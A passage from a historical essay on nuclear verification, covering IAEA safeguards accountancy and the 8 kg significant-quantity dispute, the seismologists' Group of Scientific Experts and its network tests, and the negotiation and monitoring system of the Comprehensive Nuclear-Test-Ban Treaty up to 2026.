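For example, if each of 200 containers should hold 1 kg of plutonium, a state would have to empty eight to obtain a significant quantity. For 90 percent detection, β is 0.1, and its eighth root is about 0.75. The formula gives slightly more than 50, so inspectors check 51 containers, about a quarter of the store. For 95 percent detection, they have to check 63.

A state could also take half the plutonium from each of 16 containers. The inspectors would need to check only 27, but they would have to measure the contents well enough to notice that half was missing. If the state took 40 grams from every container, checking a single one would be enough, provided the instrument could reliably detect a 4 percent shortfall. When the theft is spread over more containers, inspectors can check fewer of them but must measure each more accurately.

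### Large plants and the one-percent problem

At a large reprocessing plant, measurement error can be many times larger than a significant quantity. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an uncertainty of 1 percent, taken here as one standard deviation, the error is 80 kg. Even when nothing is missing, the material unaccounted for (MUF) will vary around zero by roughly that amount. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.

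A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. Accountancy alone can detect a loss 95 percent of the time only if the loss is twice as large, about 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. A theft of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than no theft.

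Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument in 1990 about Japan's planned reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, reports that Miller put the smallest detectable loss at 246 kg of plutonium with one inventory a year. More frequent inventories would help, since less plutonium passes through the plant between them. But on the simple assumptions above, even with four a year the smallest detectable loss would be about 66 kg, or eight significant quantities.

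The IAEA had acknowledged the difficulty well before Miller's paper. In 1983 it called it unreasonable to set a target that was technically unachievable, and distinguished the general detection goals from the "inspection goal" for each plant, which allowed for what instruments could measure. At a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, the inspection goal was as high as five significant quantities. The agency argued that a state that diverted this uranium would still have to enrich it or irradiate it in a reactor, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the diversion. Most of the large plants handling plutonium or highly enriched uranium were in nuclear-weapon states, and none was yet under safeguards. All but one of the smaller plants could meet the standard of one significant quantity, though sometimes with difficulty.

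The agency also relied on seals, cameras and, at some larger plants, inspectors who were always present. These could reveal an unreported removal too small for the accounts to show, but the IAEA had no satisfactory way to calculate how much they added to the probability of detection. The reply is a reasonable defence of the goals as planning targets, but it also means the 90 to 95 percent figure never described the whole system. Miller thought the goals should serve as performance standards, partly to keep international safeguards credible.

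Later cases at two plants support the critics on speed. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, which opened in 1988, powder stuck to the equipment and the MUF grew to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator's instrument could measure this residue only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. According to Lyman, the operator resisted opening the equipment until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public. The clean-up and new equipment cost $100 million, and the operator reported in 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

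At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. The plant was under European safeguards with the same one-month goal, but the loss drew attention only after about eight months, in March 2005. The first clue was an accounting discrepancy, which appeared before any safety alarm, so the method did eventually work.

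### The dispute over 8 kilograms

Critics also argued that 8 kg was too high. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, Cochran and Paine (1995) proposed lowering the IAEA's figure to 1 kg. They noted that the Nagasaki bomb had used 6.1 kg of plutonium, and estimated that 3 kg in the same design would still produce an explosion of about a kiloton. In 1951 the United States had tested a device of about that yield with 1 to 2 kg. American regulators applied their strictest security rules to 2 kg or more of plutonium.

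The IAEA defended the 8 kg figure on the grounds that it included manufacturing losses and applied to a country building its first bomb. It argued in 1983 that making a bomb with less required highly sophisticated techniques available to nuclear-weapon states. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers had known these techniques by the early 1950s, that much of the information was now public, and that countries such as Japan and Germany were technically sophisticated. They also thought it unwise to allow for losses, since a state could recover much of the scrap.

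The critics have the better case on the physics, but a lower figure would have made inspection much more expensive. In the store of 200 containers, one empty container would be a significant quantity, and inspectors would have to check 180 instead of 51. At the large reprocessing plant, the detectable loss would still be 264 kg, because changing the definition does not improve the instruments. Cochran and Paine themselves reported that the reasons given for keeping the old values included a shortage of money and some plants' inability to meet even the existing standard.

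Their best practical argument was that lowering the figure from 8 kg to 1 kg would let inspectors demand a clean-out sooner. They imagined a fuel plant where 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in equipment and operators can measure it to within 10 percent. The uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year, so it would pass 1 kg in the first year, giving inspectors grounds to open the equipment, but would take about five years to approach 8 kg. The IAEA nevertheless kept the 8 kg figure.

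### Only what states declared

All these calculations start from a list of nuclear material that the state itself provides. Safeguards have a good record on this declared material. In 1982 the IAEA carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities and resolved every anomaly it found. In 1981, however, it completed only 54 percent of the inspection effort planned in its agreements with states. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, know of no significant diversion of declared material under a Non-Proliferation Treaty agreement.

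INFCIRC/153 gave the IAEA the right and duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state had declared it. But routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities. The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, though states and officials came to see that power as confrontational. Rosenthal and colleagues trace these gaps partly to the compromises of 1970 and 1971 and partly to how the agency later applied the agreement.

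In 1983 the IAEA said openly that its inspectors had no right to search a country for unreported plants, and argued that no state would let foreigners move around freely looking for them. It expected other countries' intelligence services to notice any significant secret facility. A 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium from a declared store would not help inspectors detect plutonium made somewhere else. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had pursued part of a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones IAEA inspectors were visiting.

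## 1976 to 1993: the Group of Scientific Experts builds and tests a seismic network

Unlike the IAEA's advisers, who chose their numbers for a treaty already in force, seismologists who wanted to monitor a ban on underground nuclear tests had no treaty to work from. They were only occasionally invited to the multilateral disarmament forum in Geneva, then called the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament and, from 1984, the Conference on Disarmament. In July 1973, experts from several countries, including Sweden, the United States, Canada and Japan, brought papers on seismic verification to one of the forum's meetings.

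After the meeting, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers from Sweden's defence research establishment, concluded that occasional meetings would not lead to anything concrete. They wanted a group that worked continuously under the Geneva forum, with a consistent agenda and a clear mandate from governments, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a lecture by an Italian seismologist who was also at the meeting.

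### How Sweden obtained the mandate

Sweden circulated a working paper in March 1976 and formally proposed the group on 22 April. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976) shows Britain, Canada and the Netherlands supporting the proposal the same day, though not all for the same reasons. The British ambassador, Mark Allen, argued that below a certain magnitude seismologists could not tell an explosion from an earthquake, so a test of up to 50 kilotons might in some circumstances go unrecognised. Britain therefore thought national seismic means could not adequately verify a complete ban. Allen welcomed the group because international cooperation might still make larger events easier to identify.

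Basham (1976), in *Canada's Role in International Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban*, an internal paper by a government seismologist, called Canada's support for Sweden "belated and unenthusiastic". Basham pointed out that Canada already sent its earthquake records abroad, so other governments would use them to look for explosions whether or not it joined in. By joining, Canada could at least make sure that the records were accurate. He estimated that this would require anything from no extra staff to three people and $70,000 a year.

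The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the forum, so the proposal needed the support of both. After informal consultations, the American chairman read out a revised text on 20 July. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirteenth Meeting* (1976) gives the text and the changes. Delegations had removed "governmental" from "governmental experts", added a reference to costs and replaced "experimental tests" with "experimental exercises". The forum adopted the text on 22 July.

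### What the group could and could not do

The mandate, printed in full in the annual report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976), required the experts to specify an international system for detecting, locating and identifying seismic events. They had to select existing or planned stations, decide what data the stations should send and how, work out procedures for data centres, and estimate the cost. They also had to estimate how well the system would perform, if possible from experiments.

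The experts were not to "assess the adequacy of such a system" for verifying a test ban. They were to give governments factual results and leave that judgement to the governments. They therefore did not have to choose a detection threshold, as the experts in 1958 had. The mandate also protected governments by stating that nominating an expert to study the measures did not mean a country accepted them as adequate.

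The group could study only seismology. It had no authority to negotiate a treaty, and the system it designed would not determine whether a particular event was a bomb. At the second session, in February 1977, the Soviet expert said that his country would identify events by its own national technical means, with the help of the international data. Basham (1977), in *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, a confidential account for the Canadian government, had no doubt that the United States would also insist on purely national decisions, and thought Britain's position was similar. Some Scandinavian experts seemed to imagine a "super data centre" that would do the whole job, but Basham thought they had not worked through the practicalities.

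### Members, meetings and consensus

Experts from 12 member states and five invited countries came to the first session in August 1976. Romania was the only Warsaw Pact country among them. The Soviet Union had joined by the following February, and Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany all took part in at least one of the first four sessions. Inviting non-members was useful because countries such as Norway and Australia had seismologists and territory that a global network could use. According to the group's third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), experts from 30 states had by then taken part in that round of work, with China as an observer.

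Dahlman recalls that the group met for four weeks a year. The session dates in the group's report add up to somewhat less than that in 1980 and 1981, and to about four weeks in 1982. Most of the work took place in the members' home countries, where hundreds of people built stations and wrote software. The experts brought their results to Geneva in more than 200 working papers between 1980 and 1984.

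Five study groups turned these papers into draft chapters, each under a convenor and a co-convenor. In 1986, three of the five pairs came from opposite sides of the Cold War: Canada with East Germany, West Germany with Czechoslovakia, and Norway with Bulgaria. Under their mandate, the experts were to seek consensus, but any of them could add a separate view. In 1984 they reached consensus on the whole main part of their report and on the appendices with recommendations and technical instructions. Other appendices summarised national studies and reflected the views of individual countries. The group adopted the report unanimously on that basis.

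The forum changed its chairman at every meeting, but the group elected its own chairmen and kept them for years. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden led it from 1976 until his death in November 1982, and Dahlman led it from February 1983 until it ended in 1996. Frode Ringdal was scientific secretary for all 20 years, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna), published by the Norwegian seismological institute where he worked. Dahlman credits this continuity and the long mandate for the group's steady progress.

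### The 1978 design

The group delivered its first report in March 1978. It proposed a network of more than 50 stations, an exchange of data over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication system, which carried weather reports between countries, and international data centres. An event would pass through the system in five steps:

1. The ground moves at a station. An analyst reads the recording and measures each signal: when it arrived, how large it was, how long each oscillation lasted. A weak event called for eight such measurements and a strong one for 52.
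2. The station's country sends these measurements to the data centres as a short coded message. The group called them Level I data, and every station would send them routinely.
3. The centres work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, then calculate its position, depth, time and magnitude. They send the resulting list of events, called a bulletin, to all participants.
4. A government that finds an event suspicious asks for the full recordings, or waveforms. These are Level II data, and countries would supply them only on request, through an international centre.
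5. That government decides for itself what the event was.

The third step is a calculation with four unknowns, namely latitude, longitude, depth and the time at which the event began. If a signal reaches station *i* at time *tᵢ*, the centre looks for a starting time *t₀* and a position such that

*tᵢ ≈ t₀ + T(Δᵢ, h)*

at every station, where *T* is the known travel time of a seismic wave over distance *Δᵢ* from a source at depth *h*. Four arrival times are the minimum, and more stations make the answer more reliable. Depth is especially useful, because nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down, so a reliably deep event must be an earthquake. It is also hard to measure, and in 1984 the group put better depth estimates at the top of its list of improvements to event location.

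The experts separated the two levels of data because waveforms were far too large to send over the communications links of the time. A telex line in the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second. In the group's 1991 test, national centres sent about 12 megabytes a day between them, and one day's data would have taken two weeks to send over a single telex line. Even Level I data required a lot of work. In February 1977 the Japanese expert complained that the proposed list of measurements would overload many stations, while Swedish experts wanted to add measurements that would help to identify explosions.

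Relying on measurements had drawbacks that became clearer later. If an analyst overlooked a faint signal, the international centres would never learn of it. The centres would also have to trust each government's readings from its own territory until somebody asked for the waveforms.

Little of this was new to seismologists. A 1969 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, had already suggested a network of 50 to 100 good stations. Basham (1977), in *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, expected the final report to contain no "striking revelations" for his profession. He thought its importance might lie in two dozen seismologists from East, West and non-aligned countries reaching agreement after two years of discussion.

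### Politics inside a scientific report

The experts reached agreement partly by choosing wording that avoided disputes. Several delegates said in 1977 that the system needed only one international data centre. The Soviet Union insisted on having a centre on its own territory, for reasons Basham never learned, so there had to be at least two. When the Dutch expert objected that this was a political requirement and outside the group's remit, the Soviet delegates pointed out that the meteorological network had three main nodes. The experts settled on a sentence proposing more than one centre to give "a reliability acceptable to all", and nobody objected further.

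The group also argued over how to calculate what the network could detect. The Soviet expert asked for an extra calculation in which every station performed as well as a modern, quiet one. Basham assumed he wanted to make the network look as capable as possible, since Moscow held that national means and exchanged data could verify a ban without on-site inspection. The group agreed to run the calculation, and Basham wanted the report to qualify the result.

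The United States did not want the group to discuss estimates of explosive yield, so the experts moved the subject to an appendix. Dahlman, who was drafting it, then cut all the tables and figures and a passage on how the same magnitude could correspond to different yields at the American and Soviet test sites. That difference had distorted the arguments of 1959, and it was a scientific question that a seismological group could have examined. Basham learned in private conversations why the passage had been cut. The Swedes had decided not to press anything controversial during the test-ban talks that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun.

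The experts also disagreed about when to test the system. Norway wanted to start at once and have results by the end of 1978. The Soviet Union proposed an experiment with 45 to 50 stations and three data centres, but only after a test-ban treaty had come into force. The group postponed the decision.

### The talks stop and the group continues

The three-power talks ran from 1977 to 1980 and made real progress toward a treaty against weapon tests, with a protocol to cover nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as excavation. When the Geneva forum renewed the group's mandate in August 1979, it described the data exchange as part of such a treaty. The seismologists could expect the technical annex they were preparing to be needed soon.

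The talks adjourned in November 1980 without a treaty, and in 1982 President Reagan's administration decided not to resume them. By 1984 the Conference on Disarmament could not agree on a mandate for a committee to consider a test ban. The group kept working under its instructions from August 1979, which were still in force twelve years later. Each new session needed the Conference's approval, so any member could probably have ended the work by withholding consent, but none did.

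During these years the experts ran two trial exchanges of abbreviated Level I data and persuaded the World Meteorological Organization to carry seismic messages regularly from December 1983. They also found that most good stations were still in the northern hemisphere, as they had been in 1978, and that nobody had much experience of sending data from Africa, South America or Antarctica. Theoretical estimates of the network's performance had gone out of date as countries opened and closed stations. The group decided that only a full trial would show what the system could do.

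### GSETT-1: measurements by weather telegraph

The group's first large technical test ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984, and its data centres kept issuing bulletins for another month. According to Dahlman, 75 stations in 37 countries took part. The stations reported only Level I data, almost all of it from natural earthquakes, to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Governments mostly used equipment they already had. Canada's contribution included a station at Glen Almond in Quebec, one of 19 in an existing regional network (North and Basham, 1985, *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts (GSE)*).

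The Soviet Union had given up its 1977 condition, since it was running a data centre in a worldwide trial with no treaty in force and no negotiations in progress.

The weather network carried the messages without distortion in many parts of the world, and most of the procedures for collecting and analysing them worked. The group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) was vague about the rest, stating that "in some areas further developments are necessary". The experts had hoped to finish their full report at the March 1986 session, but had to redraft so much of it that they ran out of time. They completed it in August, 19 months after the last bulletin.

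At the same session, some delegations argued that the group's work was "organically linked" with progress towards a treaty and should take account of that progress. Others replied that doing so lay outside the experts' scientific task. The group recorded both positions without naming the countries. That August, with Mikhail Gorbachev now in power, the Soviet Union proposed that countries exchange Level II data as well.

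### GSETT-2: waveforms and four data centres

In 1987 the group decided to test an exchange of waveforms. By then many stations recorded digitally, and computers could send the recordings over telephone lines and satellite links. The new design also gave a larger role to seismic arrays, which are groups of instruments laid out in a pattern and operated together. Adding their recordings strengthens a signal that reaches all of them, while random noise partly cancels. If the noise at each of *N* instruments is independent, this can increase the signal's amplitude relative to the noise by a factor of up to √*N*, so nine instruments can give a threefold improvement. Differences in arrival time across the array also show which direction the wave came from.

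Preparations took more than three years. Twenty-four countries took part in a trial at the end of 1990. The group told the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that it regretted the small number from South America and Africa. Finland and Austria helped Zambia and Peru to join. The full test began on 22 April 1991 and collected data for 42 days. The satellite link between Moscow and Washington came into service a week after the start.

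Dahlman describes participation as similar to that of 1984, but the preliminary results that the group gave the Conference on Disarmament (1991) show a somewhat smaller test, with 60 stations, 12 of them arrays, in 34 countries. The test was far more ambitious in other ways. More than 100 people worked in the national data centres, and four international centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, each received some 65,000 signal detections and more than 80,000 waveform segments.

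The communications worked well, apart from the weather network, which was too slow for large files. Fewer than 2 percent of messages had formatting errors. The analysis was less satisfactory:

- About a fifth of the detections arrived after the deadline, and the final bulletins usually came out a day or two later than planned. A few were more than two weeks late.
- The centres could not match more than half of the detections to any event. Part of the reason was geography. About half of the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up large numbers of quarry blasts and small rock movements in mines, often at only one station.
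- All four centres reported only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins. At least three reported 60 percent, so for the other 40 percent no more than two centres had found the event.
- The calculated positions of larger earthquakes were scattered around the boundaries between the Earth's plates, where most of them should have lain.

The disagreement between centres was a serious problem for verification. All four were supposed to follow the same procedures, and they exchanged draft lists every day to reconcile their results, but an event on one centre's list could still be missing from another's. In a dispute over a suspected test, each side could have cited the list that supported its position.

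The group also admitted that it had not yet studied how to use the data to tell explosions from earthquakes, although it called this crucial for governments. Estimating the system's ability to identify events had been part of the group's mandate since 1976. The waveforms from 1991 were the experts' first common data set for the task.

### One centre and a continuous signal

The group finished its technical evaluation in March 1992, according to its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1992). According to Dahlman, the test and better computers and communications led to two main changes. About 50 primary stations would send their digital recordings continuously, and about 100 auxiliary stations would supply data on request. A single international centre in Washington would replace the four international centres.

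| | 1978 design | GSETT-1 (1984) | GSETT-2 (1991) | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stations | More than 50 | 75 | 60 | About 50 primary, 100 auxiliary |
| Sent routinely | Measurements | Measurements | Measurements and pieces of waveform | Continuous waveforms from primary stations |
| Sent on request | Waveforms | Not tested | Further waveforms | Waveforms from auxiliary stations |
| International centres | More than one | 3 | 4 | 1 |

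The results of 1991 help explain both changes. When the international centres asked for extra pieces of waveform, their analysts found several hundred signals that nobody had reported. With continuous recordings, a centre could search for faint signals itself instead of depending on what an analyst in each country had noticed. Once the primary stations had found an event, auxiliary stations could help locate it without the expense of a permanent link.

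With a single centre, nobody had to reconcile four inconsistent lists every day. Several experts had already considered one centre sufficient in 1977. The second test gave them evidence for this view, but the end of the Cold War probably mattered as much, since the Soviet Union had previously insisted on a centre of its own. Every government could still get the raw data and check the centre's work.

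Dahlman writes that the 1978 design became the basis of the monitoring system in the eventual treaty. That is true of its outline of stations, links and processing, but much of what passed through the system had changed completely. That change required the two tests and 13 years of progress in computing. The group tried the new arrangement in GSETT-3, which began in 1995, after treaty negotiations had opened.

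### A substitute for negotiations?

On the day the forum heard the final text of the mandate, Nigeria's ambassador, B. Akporode Clark, complained that the forum tended to become a place for "endless scientific studies" unconnected to any draft treaty. He was speaking generally and did not mention the Swedish proposal, but his complaint fits much of what followed. For 13 years after the three-power talks stopped, governments that would not negotiate a ban could send seismologists to Geneva twice a year and cite their cooperation. The United States hosted a data centre in both tests while opposing a comprehensive treaty.

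Dahlman denies that anyone saw the work as a substitute for negotiations. He chaired the group for 13 years, so he is not a neutral witness, and he can speak better about what the experts intended than about how governments used them. The quarrel of March 1986 suggests that some delegations did worry about technical work continuing with no treaty in view.

But the accusation is serious only if the group delayed a treaty, and there is little sign that it did. Verification was never the only obstacle. At the expert meeting in April 1976, Britain had explained why nuclear-armed states might want to go on testing, and better seismology could not remove those reasons. If the Conference had closed the group in 1982, that is very unlikely to have made the Reagan administration resume negotiations. More likely, negotiators in 1994 would have had to start from a design on paper, as their predecessors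 did in 1958.

The claim that the group built trust is harder to test, but Soviet behaviour offers some evidence. In February 1977 John Filson, the American expert, suggested half-seriously that everybody send sample recordings to Basham for analysis, hoping to obtain some from the Soviet Union. The Soviet expert, Ivan Passetchnik, replied that this would burden Basham too much. By 1991 the Soviet Union was exchanging waveforms with the United States over a direct link. Gorbachev's policies surely account for a large part of that change. But the Soviet Union had joined the 1984 test before he came to power, when its relations with the United States were bad and the two governments were not negotiating about nuclear testing.

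The group also trained people. Many of its members later worked on putting the treaty's monitoring system into operation, and Dahlman counts this shared learning among the group's main results. He also concludes that complex verification problems need long-term work within a coordinating framework, because occasional meetings and publications cannot make substantial progress on their own. He and Israelsson had reached the same conclusion in 1973. The experience of the 1980s shows that such work also depends on governments, which kept paying for stations and staff through more than a decade without a treaty to monitor.

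## 1994 to today: from the experts' design to the test-ban treaty

On 25 January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament told its members to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests that would be "multilaterally and effectively verifiable". They were to take account of the Group of Scientific Experts' work and set up at least two working groups, one on verification and one on legal and institutional questions. This gave the seismologists a negotiation to serve for the first time in more than 13 years. ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), one of a series of reports on the talks by a consortium of British research groups, reproduces the mandate in full.

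Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who first chaired the verification group, began by sending delegations four questions: what verification was for, which methods it should use, what delegations could reasonably expect for their money and whether the treaty should leave room for new methods. In *Unfinished Business*, Johnson (2009), who had campaigned for a test ban before reporting on the talks from Geneva, found wide agreement in the replies on four monitoring technologies and some form of on-site inspection. Russia wanted to start with a modest system and add to it. Britain, France and the United States objected that this would commit them to open-ended verification.

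The GSE's mandate covered only seismology, so experts inside the talks had to design the rest. Peter Marshall, a British seismologist and a GSE member since 1976, led this work. His experts compared seven technologies and drew up six possible networks. Four were designed to detect explosions of 1 kiloton, one explosions of 5 kilotons, and one explosions of 100 tons. Unlike the experts of 1958, who had recommended a single network, Marshall offered a choice and explained the political consequences of each option. Johnson thinks this made the disagreements less political.

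The delegates chose 1 kiloton. Some feared, with reason, that the five recognised nuclear powers would treat this as permission for smaller tests. According to ACRONYM, the United States wanted to allow explosions of up to 4 pounds (1.8 kg), Russia at least 10 tons and France reportedly 100 to 300 tons. Marshall replied that 1 kiloton was a basis for designing an affordable network, not a limit on the ban. In August 1995 France and the United States accepted a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and the other three later followed. The treaty therefore prohibits explosions far smaller than those its network was designed to detect. The experts expected the network to detect many of these anyway, and thought that not knowing which would deter a state from cheating.

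### Four networks

The International Monitoring System (IMS) has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, close to the design the GSE reached after its 1991 test. In January 1996, Russia asked for four more seismic and radionuclide stations near the other nuclear powers' test sites. It argued that its own site at Novaya Zemlya was more closely watched than Nevada, and a ban on even tiny explosions made sensitivity near existing sites more important. China objected that its site at Lop Nur was already watched more closely than the world average. The United States brokered a compromise that moved one planned station from California to Nevada and another, in Kazakhstan, closer to the Chinese border.

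Radionuclide stations collect the radioactive products of an explosion from the air. The experts wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion within 14 days, and estimated this would take 70 to 80 stations. Russia preferred about 20, with three aircraft to take samples after a suspicious event, because violations would be rare and a permanent network would be expensive. Other delegations worried about who would own and fly the aircraft, and Russia dropped the idea as part of the deal over test sites.

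All but one of the delegations in the radionuclide group also wanted to monitor noble gases such as xenon, which can leak from an underground explosion. They pointed out that this would help expose a decoupled test, in which the explosion is muffled by setting it off in a cavity. China's experts replied that sensors would work only very close to the explosion and would add greatly to the cost. China eventually accepted gas monitoring at half of the 80 stations.

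The hydroacoustic network detects explosions in the ocean, where sound can travel thousands of kilometres. Delegates first favoured 16 stations but cut the number to 11 to save money. The infrasound network detects the very low-pitched sound of explosions in the atmosphere. China and Pakistan would have preferred satellites and about 60 sensors for the electromagnetic pulse that a nuclear explosion gives off. Most delegations thought a dedicated satellite system too expensive, and some experts doubted that software could tell the pulse from lightning.

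| Network | What it records | Stations |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground movement, sent continuously | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground movement, sent on request | 120 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and noble gases at 40 stations | 80 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 |

Sixteen laboratories for analysing radioactive samples bring the total to 337 facilities.

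### GSETT-3

While the diplomats negotiated, the GSE began its third large test, GSETT-3, in January 1995. It used a single prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, instead of the four centres used in 1991. By August, 37 primary and 75 auxiliary stations were taking part, and 27 of the primary stations were among the 50 that negotiators had chosen for the treaty. Dahlman reported that the system could locate events to within about 1,000 square kilometres, and more precisely in well-covered regions. Coverage of the southern oceans was still poor.

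The prototype centre ran until February 2000. According to Console, more than 50 countries took part by supplying stations, data or staff, and the centre received data from over 200 facilities, which eventually covered all four technologies. Its reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, or about 50 a day. Engineers transferred its software in stages to the permanent International Data Centre in Vienna, finishing early in 2002. Many of the people trained in Virginia later worked for the new system.

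Most of these results came too late to affect the treaty, which was finished in 1996. The test was more useful for starting up the system, because Vienna received software and analysts who had five years of practice.

### Who judges an event

Negotiators also had to decide what the data centre should provide to governments. The United States wanted it to process and distribute data but leave all interpretation to governments, since judging compliance was their responsibility. Developing countries replied that few of them could analyse so much data, so in practice a handful of rich states would judge compliance.

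Ralph Alewine, the American expert coordinating this part of the talks, circulated three options in February 1996 and presented the one closest to his government's position as the cheapest. It was the cheapest for the organisation, but other delegates pointed out that it would cost the most for countries that had to pay for their own analysis. Germany sided with the developing countries. Under the compromise reached in May, the centre screens events against standard criteria, filters data as each government requests and offers technical help. Governments still decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

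### Thirty votes for an inspection

An expert group led by John Zucca, a member of the American delegation, listed what inspectors should look for after a suspected test. Aftershocks and radioactive xenon fade within weeks, while an underground cavity or rubble zone lasts much longer. Most delegations accepted the list, which was similar to the one drawn up in Geneva in 1958, but they disagreed about who could send the inspectors.

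The United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop it, because delay would destroy evidence. China, India, Pakistan and Israel wanted the Council to approve each inspection first. They feared spying or harassment, and Israel was particularly worried that its neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona. Pakistan also questioned the need for haste, arguing that a well-hidden test might produce hardly any aftershocks or escaping gas.

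Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in 1996, proposed approval by a simple majority of the 51-member Council, or 26 votes. China first wanted two-thirds, or 34, and then offered to accept three-fifths, or 31. The United States at first refused, but settled for 30 when China made clear it would not sign otherwise. As in the 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections, there was no scientific basis for choosing one number over another.

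ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reprints the resulting rules. Only a state can request an inspection. The Council has four days to decide, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request, which partly addresses the American concern about evidence. The inspection then continues unless a majority votes to end it after the first progress report, due within 25 days. Drilling needs separate approval. The inspected state may protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty, but must try to show its compliance another way.

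### National intelligence

The United States also insisted that states be allowed to base their requests on their own intelligence. It cited Iraq, whose nuclear programme international inspectors had missed before 1991. American negotiators were also thinking about ratification, because the Pentagon and intelligence agencies might tell the Senate that a treaty without this right was unverifiable. China and Pakistan objected that only a few countries had such intelligence and that those countries could use it selectively. Both said they had already suffered from false American claims. Russia would accept data from satellites and sensors but not from spies or intercepted messages.

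France suggested a compromise in which an inspection request based on IMS data would go ahead unless the Council stopped it, while one based on national data would need the Council's approval. The United States rejected any arrangement that gave its data less weight. The final text allows a request to rest on IMS data, on technical information from national means or on both, if the state obtained its information in line with international law. Russia understood that condition to exclude espionage.

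### The 44 states

Negotiators left the conditions for entry into force until late in the talks. Britain, Russia and China wanted the treaty to take effect only when all eight states thought capable of testing had joined: the five nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. Without this condition, the three might have had to give up testing while a potential rival remained free to continue. Most other delegations, eventually including the United States and France, wanted a way round the condition so that one country could not block the treaty. India objected to any rule that put pressure on it to join, and wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming within a fixed time.

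In May 1996 Britain proposed a list of 37 countries that would host primary seismic stations or radionuclide laboratories for the IMS, all of which would have to ratify the treaty. This turned the experts' choice of sites into a means of pressuring India, which responded by withdrawing its facilities from the network. When the treaty opened for signature, it still listed four of those stations as "to be determined".

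Ramaker replaced the British list with a list of the 44 members of the Conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. India could not get off this list by withdrawing a station, so it used the consensus rule to stop the Conference from adopting the treaty. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature two weeks later.

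The test-ban treaty is still not in force. By February 2026, 178 countries had ratified it, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing, the same number as at the end of 2008. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

The US Senate voted against ratification in October 1999, and verification was one of the opponents' main objections. Johnson finds this surprising because American negotiators had obtained everything they considered essential for verification. She favors the treaty, but the negotiating record supports her claim on the main American demands, apart from the concession on Council votes.

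### What the network has recorded

The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty, already runs the monitoring system, although the treaty has not entered into force. When North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, about 60 percent of the system was complete, and 20 seismic and radionuclide stations detected the low-yield explosion. The system has since detected all five of North Korea's later tests, according to the CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd (CTBTO, 2026). These were useful trials, but North Korea announced its tests, so they do not show how well the system would detect one that a country tried to hide.

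Floyd put the current detection threshold at about 500 tonnes, half the yield the negotiators had designed for. By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities. The repair of a hydroacoustic station has brought the hydroacoustic network to full coverage, a first for the system, according to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

The dispute is now about explosions with yields below 500 tonnes. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries, and soon afterwards he accused Russia and China of testing in secret. His energy secretary said that the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions. IMS data could not settle a dispute about secret tests if the tests were small enough.

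In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official gave the event's magnitude as 2.75, and Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reports that the official said China had used decoupling to conceal it. China denied the accusation.

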